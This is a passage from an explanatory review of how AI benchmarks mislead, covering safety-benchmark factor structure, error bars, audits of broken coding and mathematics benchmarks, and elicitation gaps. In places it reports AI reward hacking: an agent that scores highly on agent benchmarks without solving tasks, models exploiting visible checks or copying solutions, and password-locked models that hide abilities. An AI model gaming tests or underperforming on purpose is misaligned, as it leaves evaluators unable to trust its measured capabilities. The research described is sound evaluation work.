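The names of the factors are less certain than the grouping. The three groups match the scoring methods suspiciously well, with all four benchmarks scored by judge models in one group and both benchmarks scored by matching set phrases in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test whether scoring method explains the grouping. A real trade-off between caution and helpfulness is a good explanation for the refusal strictness factor. "Contextual harm" is more doubtful, because AdvBench was designed as a refusal test and one of the statistical criteria supported only two factors. The truthfulness factor might partly reflect general capability, which the study could not check because it included no capability benchmarks. The researchers say that the names are "not necessarily validated constructs".

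Even two factors are enough to cast doubt on a single overall safety score. If a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 10 points each on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average rises by 3.3 points only because strictness raises scores on two of the three tests. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs was 0.10.

The study also found that three sets of 25 questions ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full factor scores, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Short tests could therefore replace long ones and make frequent testing cheaper, but a short version of a faulty benchmark has the same faults. Patterns of answers may be more useful for spotting unusual behaviour. When the researchers told models to be extra cautious on only some questions, an automatic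 check flagged at least 80% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Models trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

### The effect of model size

Reasoning and knowledge scores may look alike partly because larger models do better on both. The openly available models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores would also be closely correlated, because older children do better on both, but that wouldn't make reading and arithmetic the same skill.

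Suppose reasoning and knowledge scores each correlate at 0.8 with model size and at 0.7 with each other. The standard formula for holding size constant gives a correlation of (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.17, so the two scores would be only weakly correlated among models of the same size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, and suggest that future work do so.

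*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the reviewers who worked with Bean, offers a way to do this. The factor models psychologists usually use leave out a language model's size, so the main "capability" they produce is often just size. Researchers who predict performance from size leave out measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than the usual factor model after allowing for complexity, and its capability estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the size-based alternative did.

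Kearns and Desai et al. can both be right. When people compare models of very different sizes, as they often do, current reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may fail to separate the two properties. The benchmarks may still contain information that a better analysis could extract, but readers who see only the published scores don't have that analysis.

### When weak agreement is not a fault

Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak correlations between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a safety concept may have many dimensions. They compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. Similarly, a model might avoid stereotypes in conversation but still recommend different loan decisions for men and women. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking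 via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls validation across safety benchmarks "ill-posed", because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm.

Noise can also weaken a correlation. If scores on each of two benchmarks correlate at only 0.6 between repeated runs, the two benchmarks will correlate with each other at about 0.6 even if they measure exactly the same property. But noise alone would not produce a strongly negative correlation.

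If bias does have many dimensions, a good score on a benchmark of one dimension is weak evidence about the others, and a developer who reports only BBQ accuracy has no basis for calling a model unbiased. Designers could test this explanation by naming the dimension they want to measure and checking whether benchmarks of that dimension agree. The comparison of race and gender scores was a rough test of this kind, and narrowing "bias" to "gender bias" did not produce agreement. Desai and colleagues suggest that gender bias may not be a single coherent concept either, in which case designers would have to divide it further before anyone could tell from a score what kind of unfair treatment to expect.

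## Sampling error, faulty test items and exploitable scoring

A benchmark can measure the right property and still give a misleading score. The questions may happen to suit the model, the answer key may contain errors, or the model may have found a way to earn points without doing the task. Standard statistics can estimate how much the choice of questions affects the score, but they can't detect the other two problems.

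### How much of a difference is luck

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. A different sample would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is:

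standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 50% to 70%.

Suppose a rival scores 66%. If each model answered a separate sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.9² + 4.7²), or 6.8 points. The interval for the rival's lead would run from −7 to 19 points, so the rival could be the worse model.

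Models usually answer the same questions, however, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. This removes the effect of drawing an easy or hard set, because an easy set helps both models. The benefit depends on how often the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. In every row of this table, the first model scores 60% and the second 66%.

| Only the first model is right | Only the rival is right | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the rival's lead |
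|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 26 questions | 6.8 points | −7 to 19 |
| 5 questions | 11 questions | 4.0 points | −2 to 14 |
| 0 questions | 6 questions | 2.4 points | 1 to 11 |

Only the last row gives good evidence that the rival is better. A reader can't tell from the two published scores which row applies, so Miller asks developers to publish the standard error of the difference as well.

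Smaller differences need many more questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the formula is:

number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the difference / difference²

Miller uses a variance of 1/9, which is plausible if roughly the same questions are hard for both models. Detecting a 3-point difference then requires 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations include at least 1,000.

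That figure assumes a model's answers don't vary at random, which is true only if evaluators can read the model's probability for each answer directly. They can't do this when the model reasons at length before answering. Under Miller's assumptions about random variation, collecting one answer per question raises the requirement to about 3,900 questions. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to about 1,260, but no number of extra answers can bring it below the original figure.

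Miller advises evaluators not to remove the randomness in a model's answers by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much they vary. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 100%, for an average of 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it is right on the three quarters of questions where that chance is above half, and it scores 75%. The result is repeatable, but it overstates how well the model does at its normal setting.

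### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several questions wrong, so evaluators learn less from those questions than from the same number of unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for how much scores within a group rise and fall together.

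| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The correction triples the standard error on DROP, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. It hardly changes the standard error on RACE-H. Miller praises Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for including confidence intervals, but thinks the ones for reading tests are probably too narrow because they omit this correction.

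Comparing many models also makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a real difference. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free software tool for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that two thirds of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically significant. The other third were not, so the order of those neighbours was uncertain.

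Every statistical method in the tool is decades old, and a user can install it in under five minutes. Because the methods were available and easy to run, leaving them out is strong evidence of neglect. Yet only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used such methods to compare results, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still describes omitting uncertainty as part of the status quo. It also raises the possibility that people would ignore good error bars when making decisions.

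### Small samples and safety thresholds

The standard-error formula is misleading when a model never fails in a safety test. If the model behaves safely in all 50 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. It is more useful to calculate how high the true failure rate could be without making 50 safe trials surprising. A model that fails 6% of the time would still behave safely in all 50 trials about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 6% for 50 trials. A model with that failure rate would fail about 60,000 times in a million similar requests. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

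Tests of AI agents often have few trials because one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute write in *HiBayES* that Miller's methods are a good start but need roughly 20 to 30 results per group to be dependable. For smaller samples, they recommend hierarchical Bayesian models. A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. A hierarchical model also lets results from related groups inform one another, which statisticians call partial pooling.

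For example, suppose a model solves 3 of 5 tasks in one area of cybersecurity but averages 20% in the other areas. Its raw score in the first area is 60%, but five tasks are weak evidence. If the areas usually give similar results, the analysis might count the 20% average as ten extra tasks, two of them solved. The estimate would then be (3 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 33%. If the model had solved 30 of 50 tasks, the same calculation would give 53%, because the 50 actual tasks outweigh the ten extra ones.

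Partial pooling keeps evaluators from overreacting to a lucky result, but it can hide a real strength. The institute's staff had found that cyber performance can vary greatly between areas. If the model in the example is good at that kind of attack, the 33% estimate is too low, and in a safety test underestimating a model may be more dangerous than overestimating it.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticise safety thresholds that ignore uncertainty. If a developer adds safeguards when a model scores above 25% on a test, a score of 25.1% triggers them and a score of 24.9% doesn't, although the two are practically the same. A Bayesian analysis can instead estimate the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, that probability is about 44% for a model that passes 24 of 100 tasks and 62% for one that passes 26. If a policy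 required safeguards whenever the probability exceeded 10%, both models would get them.

The hierarchical model doesn't always change the answer. When Luettgau and colleagues used it to compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each, it found the same differences as conventional tests. They also declare two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too loose, because two barely tested models can have wide, nearly identical intervals even if one is much better.

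### Performance on these questions or on others like them

Uncertainty also depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of similar questions. If each model in the first example always gives the same answer to a given question, the rival's 6-point lead on those 100 questions is certain, but it may not lead on the wider pool.

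NIST's *New Report* summarizes the publication and describes an analysis of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST shows how evaluators can estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the AI Security Institute's hierarchical models. Generalized linear mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions.

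They can also separate the errors a model makes every time from those it makes only sometimes. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, a model tended to get the same question right or wrong each time, and the questions varied more in difficulty. On the arguments, models were less consistent when asked the same question again. A user could reduce the inconsistent errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but that would do little for a table question the model always gets wrong.

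An interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark resembles a random sample of the wider pool. Bean and colleagues found that few designers sample at random, so most such intervals are probably too narrow for the claims people make.

Faulty scoring creates an error that a larger sample can't fix. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but the judge model that scores it also marks a tenth of the wrong answers as correct. The measured score is 64%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 65%, which excludes the true score of 60%.

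### Tests that rejected correct answers

Three recent audits found faulty scoring on a large scale. One covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used widely to measure progress. In each problem, the model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and must change the code to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the good ones.

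OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the bug report never mentioned. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed.
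- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A programmer who solved everything else but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%, barely above the best model's 80.9%.

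Some models appear to have known the hidden requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. They were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. In its written reasoning on one problem, GPT-5.2 mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much it raised their scores.

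OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these, while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found faults in 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some of those may also be broken.

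The faults in SWE-bench Pro could lower or raise scores, because some tests were too strict and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers named weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Models seem to have passed many broken tasks, since the best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%.

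Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found similar faults in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics questions. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a revised version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

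| Benchmark | Problems before the audit | Faulty problems | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 82 | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public) | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and funded FrontierMath's development, so it is not a neutral auditor. However, its published examples are easy to check, and Epoch's revision also raised other developers' scores.

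### High scores without solutions

A scoring program can also reward an agent that never attempts the task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that Berkeley researchers built to exploit weaknesses in how eight agent benchmarks award points. It scored 100% on six, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks.

This shows that a high score on those benchmarks doesn't establish that a model can do the work. It doesn't show that leading models earned their published scores this way, since the researchers designed their agent to cheat. But ordinary models sometimes take shortcuts too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report of leading models that exploited the test's software or its visible checks, though they warn that such examples don't show how common the behaviour is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent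 of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Evaluators can catch such shortcuts by reading records of what the model did, which aren't part of a published score.

### When large gaps survive

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these errors affect every model, so a much better model will still come out ahead. The FrontierMath revision supports them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked similarly on the corrected version, although scores were "higher across the board". The old version was therefore mostly good enough for choosing between models, but its scores understated how good AI was at mathematics.

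The reply holds when faults affect all models equally. Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible to pass, and two models can solve 80% and 50% of the remaining tasks. They score 56% and 35%, so their order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If they can instead solve 95% and 90% of the remaining tasks, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and evaluators who compare the models task by task need about 1.4 times as many tasks to detect it.

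Faulty tasks distort a comparison when they help one model more than another. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are broken, and a model can pass them only if it has seen their solutions. Two models can each solve 70% of the sound tasks, but one has seen the solutions to half of the broken ones. That model scores 64% and the other 49%. With thousands of tasks, the confidence interval would be narrow, which would make the false 15-point lead look more certain.

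A difference between two scores is more reliable evidence when it is larger than the share of faulty tasks. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, they can account for at most 30 points of the difference. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%, so at least 27 of those points must have come from sound tasks. That is good evidence of rapid improvement, provided models didn't also copy solutions to the sound tasks. The 6-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller than the 16.4% of problems with known faults, so it could reflect better programming, more memorization of solutions or both.

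Many popular benchmarks are saturated, so large score gaps are least common between current models, the ones people most want to compare. A buyer choosing between two of them will usually see a difference small enough for chance or a few faulty questions to explain, though an old and a new model may still be far apart.

### Why the faults came to light

Heavy use exposed these faults. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It ran a strong model on the problems 64 times to choose which ones to audit. Few people will spend that much effort on a benchmark that hardly anyone uses, so a lack of reported errors is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

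The audits can't establish how common faults are across all benchmarks, because popular benchmarks may not be typical. They may be better than average, since SWE-bench Verified had already passed expert review. But their problems may also be harder than average, which makes mistakes more likely. Private tests of dangerous capabilities have fewer outside users to notice a fault, and a test that wrongly rejects correct solutions would make a dangerous model look safe.

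Checking benchmarks is becoming easier. OpenAI says AI models can now inspect tests and failed attempts at a depth that was recently too expensive, and both OpenAI and Epoch used them to find suspect problems. Still, OpenAI did not publish its audit of SWE-bench Verified until 18 months after the benchmark's release, and developers had been reporting scores on it throughout.

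## Elicitation gaps and what a failed test can show

A benchmark with sound questions and a correct answer key can still underestimate a model, because the score also depends on how the testers run the benchmark. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with more or better elicitation. The larger the gap might be, the less a developer or regulator can conclude from a failure.

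### How one model gets several scores

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a program that has a memory fault. There are six common ways to raise the score:

1. *Prompts.* The evaluator tells the model to work through the code in stages, or shows it a similar problem with its solution.
2. *Tools.* The model gets a debugger and permission to run the program, so it can check a guess instead of relying on reasoning alone.
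3. *A scaffold.* This is the software around the model, which passes it the result of each action and asks for the next one. Some scaffolds also add a second model that gives advice.
4. *A larger budget.* Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was close to a solution.
5. *More attempts.* The evaluator runs the task again from the start, or lets the model submit another answer.
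6. *Fine-tuning.* The evaluator trains the model further on examples of successful break-ins. Unlike the other methods, this changes the model itself.

The number of attempts can make a large difference to a test's result. If the model breaks in on 5% of independent attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An evaluator who stopped after ten would have about a 60% chance of seeing no success and might report that the model can't do the task.

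The 92% chance of at least one success matters only if someone can recognise the success. An attacker who tries 50 exploits will see which one opened the system. A patient who gets 50 answers to a medical question, only a few of them right, can't test them that way, and picking one at random still gives about a 5% chance of a right answer.

The calculation also assumes a 5% chance on this particular task. A benchmark average of 5% could mean that the model always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the others, so more attempts would add nothing. Real benchmarks fall in between. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. With one long run per question, the models solved 42% on average. If they had had a 42% chance on every question, ten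 such runs would have solved over 99%. Ten shorter runs with the same total budget solved 61%.

### Early measurements of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimating how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates use only published results, and published techniques are probably the ones that worked best, so the figures don't describe a typical attempt. But they suggest that outsiders could cheaply make a model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

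The best-known example comes from Meta's cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit faults in software. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, described Naptime, a framework for running models on such problems. Naptime raised the top score on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests from 0.05 to 1.00, and on its advanced memory corruption tests from 0.24 to 0.76.

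Barnett and Thiergart attribute the first increase to two causes, the new framework and repeated attempts. With the framework, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the buffer overflow faults on a single attempt, and further attempts raised this to 100%. The framework therefore accounted for most of the gain, and the original 5% had badly understated the model's ability.

Even with a perfect score on a benchmark, the system wasn't a capable hacker, and Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. By October, Google had developed Naptime into an agent called Big Sleep, and Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent had found an exploitable fault in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the fault the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Big Sleep's success shows how soon a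 low score can become a poor guide to what AI systems can do, though it doesn't show what GPT-4 Turbo could have done in June, because Big Sleep was a later system.

### Larger budgets for newer models

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied the gap in more recent models. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run became too long for a model to read at once, it summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or repeated itself three times. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the typical level in published evaluations. Where that level varies, the comparison starts from the top of the range.

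| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
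| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models. The FrontierMath result is also imprecise because the experiment used only 12 of its problems, each worth 8.3 points.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect the large starting budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success on these benchmarks rose by about 25% as the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator using a budget at the low end of the usual range would therefore miss much more of a model's ability than the table suggests. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro may also limit the gain on that benchmark, since a larger budget won't help a model guess a requirement that is missing from the task description.

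If one method doesn't raise a model's score, another still might. Longer runs hardly improved HealthBench scores. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate runs and kept the best reply, the share of conversations with an above-median score rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit from this, a patient would need some way to identify the best reply.

Feedback also affected scores. In half the runs on Humanity's Last Exam, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved. Allowing further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the lower figure overstates performance in ordinary use, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The appropriate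 score depends on whether the user can check the answers.

### Budgets and trends

A fixed token budget can distort measurements of progress as well as individual scores. AISI points out that long tasks need more tokens, so models exhaust the budget on those tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. If newer models make better use of large budgets, a test with a small budget will miss part of the improvement.

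McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks, and on most of them they also succeeded more consistently. Their gains in token efficiency were less consistent. The researchers recommend publishing a curve of performance at many budgets and comparing models over the same range. The low end of the curve is also useful because it shows what someone with little money could do.

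AISI has used small budgets for some of its own trend estimates. It limited models to 2.5 million tokens when measuring the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time. The task set limited the newest models' results more than the budget did, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks within the limit. Those tasks would take a person up to 12 hours. For weaker models, it is harder to know how many failures were due to the budget.

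Better scaffolds don't always add much. One concern about METR's time horizons was that it measured them with its own scaffolds instead of the commercial products that programmers use. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its default scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product outperformed the default scaffolds in tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults, ReAct, does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. The comparison covers only two models and one set of tasks, but it counts against the idea that every evaluation has an elicitation gap as large as Naptime's.

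Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to act as agents, though they called this very uncertain. The recent results on scaffolds fit that suggestion. Repeated attempts also tended to help newer models less, probably because they more often succeed the first time. However, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large inference budgets to understand the cyber capabilities of recent models.

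### Finding abilities that researchers have hidden

None of these experiments can show how much ability remains undiscovered, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves and checking which methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tested whether someone without the password could restore the full performance. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough, and it sometimes also unlocked abilities other than the one in the examples. When the researchers could score answers but had no good examples, training the model by rewarding better answers still often worked, though less reliably.

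In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the abilities harder to recover by using a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting still recovered performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on the coding task would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

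Both studies support using fine-tuning, which outside testers can do only if the developer gives them suitable access. Both are limited, though, because the researchers knew which ability they had hidden and could produce examples of it. An evaluator looking for a skill that no person has would have no examples to train the model on, as Barnett and Thiergart point out for new types of security fault. Deliberately hidden abilities may also be easier or harder to recover than ones a model has never used.

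### Old models in new papers

Academic papers can also have an elicitation gap. A researcher may test an inexpensive model without tools, wait months for publication and then describe the result as a finding about "AI". In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They released their audit in May and revised it in September.

The audit began with a search for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, which found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks, mainly in medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning. Two people independently coded a small sample, and 231 of those papers served as a check on the model's judgements. The audit covered only the abstract for most papers but examined the full text of nearly 4,800.

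Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind each paper was by subtracting the score of the best model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Measure | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap, with most test dates estimated | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
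| Median gap when the paper gives its test date | 3.52 points | 746 |
| Yearly increase in the gap | 4.07 points | 12,242 |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general | 52.5% | 18,565 |
| Full texts that give the test date | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Full texts on reasoning models that say whether reasoning was on | 21.2% | 524 |

The median gap of 10.45 points is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. In the part of 2026 that the audit covers, the top model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

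The existence of a gap is better established than its size. When a paper gave no test date, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Papers that gave a date had a much smaller gap, although their authors may also have chosen models more carefully. Many papers also mention "ChatGPT" without a version. The main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5, which is probably wrong for many recent papers. Assigning versions by date instead reduced the median to 9.01 points.

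A large gap doesn't make a paper's conclusion false. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, and the best models may also fail some of the tasks. They also compared the models tested in papers with negative and positive conclusions, and found no clear difference in how strong they were. Outdated models are therefore a problem across the literature, and the audit gives no reason to think that using them mainly leads to negative conclusions.

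The audit illustrates how several omissions could combine. If each of nine choices, such as leaving out tools or using a weaker prompt, preserved 90% of performance, all nine together would preserve 39% (0.9⁹). In an example built on published SWE-bench Verified scores, the score falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is weak evidence, because several of the steps also switch to an older model and most of the others are estimates. The nine effects may also overlap.

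Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting standard called VERSIO-AI. It asks authors to state which model they tested, when and how they accessed it, and why they chose that version over a stronger one from the same family. Authors would also report any human or other comparison, the reasoning setting and effort, the tools, scaffold and prompts, and the number of runs. The final item asks whether the conclusion fits the evidence. Journals would reject a paper that omitted any of three essentials:

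- the exact model version
- whether the claim concerns the best available AI, commonly used AI or one particular type of model
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

Reporting the three items would take about two sentences. The proposal isn't quite settled, since a companion document treats the model version and test date as the essential items instead. The standard would let readers see that a paper had tested an old model once, with no tools, but it wouldn't require the author to test anything better.

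### Why a failure sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from gaps like Naptime's that no evaluation can establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A model fails either because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. To rule out poor elicitation, the testers would have to show that no other prompt, tool, budget or further training would have worked, and nobody has a principled method for showing that.

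They add that a model may be able to learn during a task. Suppose an attack requires five skills and a model narrowly fails a separate test of each. It may look safe, but information it finds during a real attempt might supply what it lacked. Testing the skills separately would not reveal this.

A failure on one of AISI's own tests proved hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. Its performance on the institute's simulated attacks was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to solve both of the institute's simulations from start to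 finish. The newer version may have been more capable, so this doesn't prove that the first one could have succeeded. But a policy based on the original failure would soon have been out of date.

A failed test can be evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks an ability. That evidence gets stronger as testers try more of the methods that usually work. Ten failed attempts with good tools and a large budget are more informative than one failed attempt without them.

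### Matching a plausible attacker

Developers can reply that to show misuse is unlikely, they need to show only that the people they are worried about couldn't get dangerous help from a model, not find the model's absolute limit. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such an argument would work for cyber attacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

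Their example concerns a person without technical skills who wants to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer would argue in five steps:

1. Identify the danger. Here it is that the model could make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for the attack, such as finding and exploiting faults in test programs, and measure how well unaided apprentices do.
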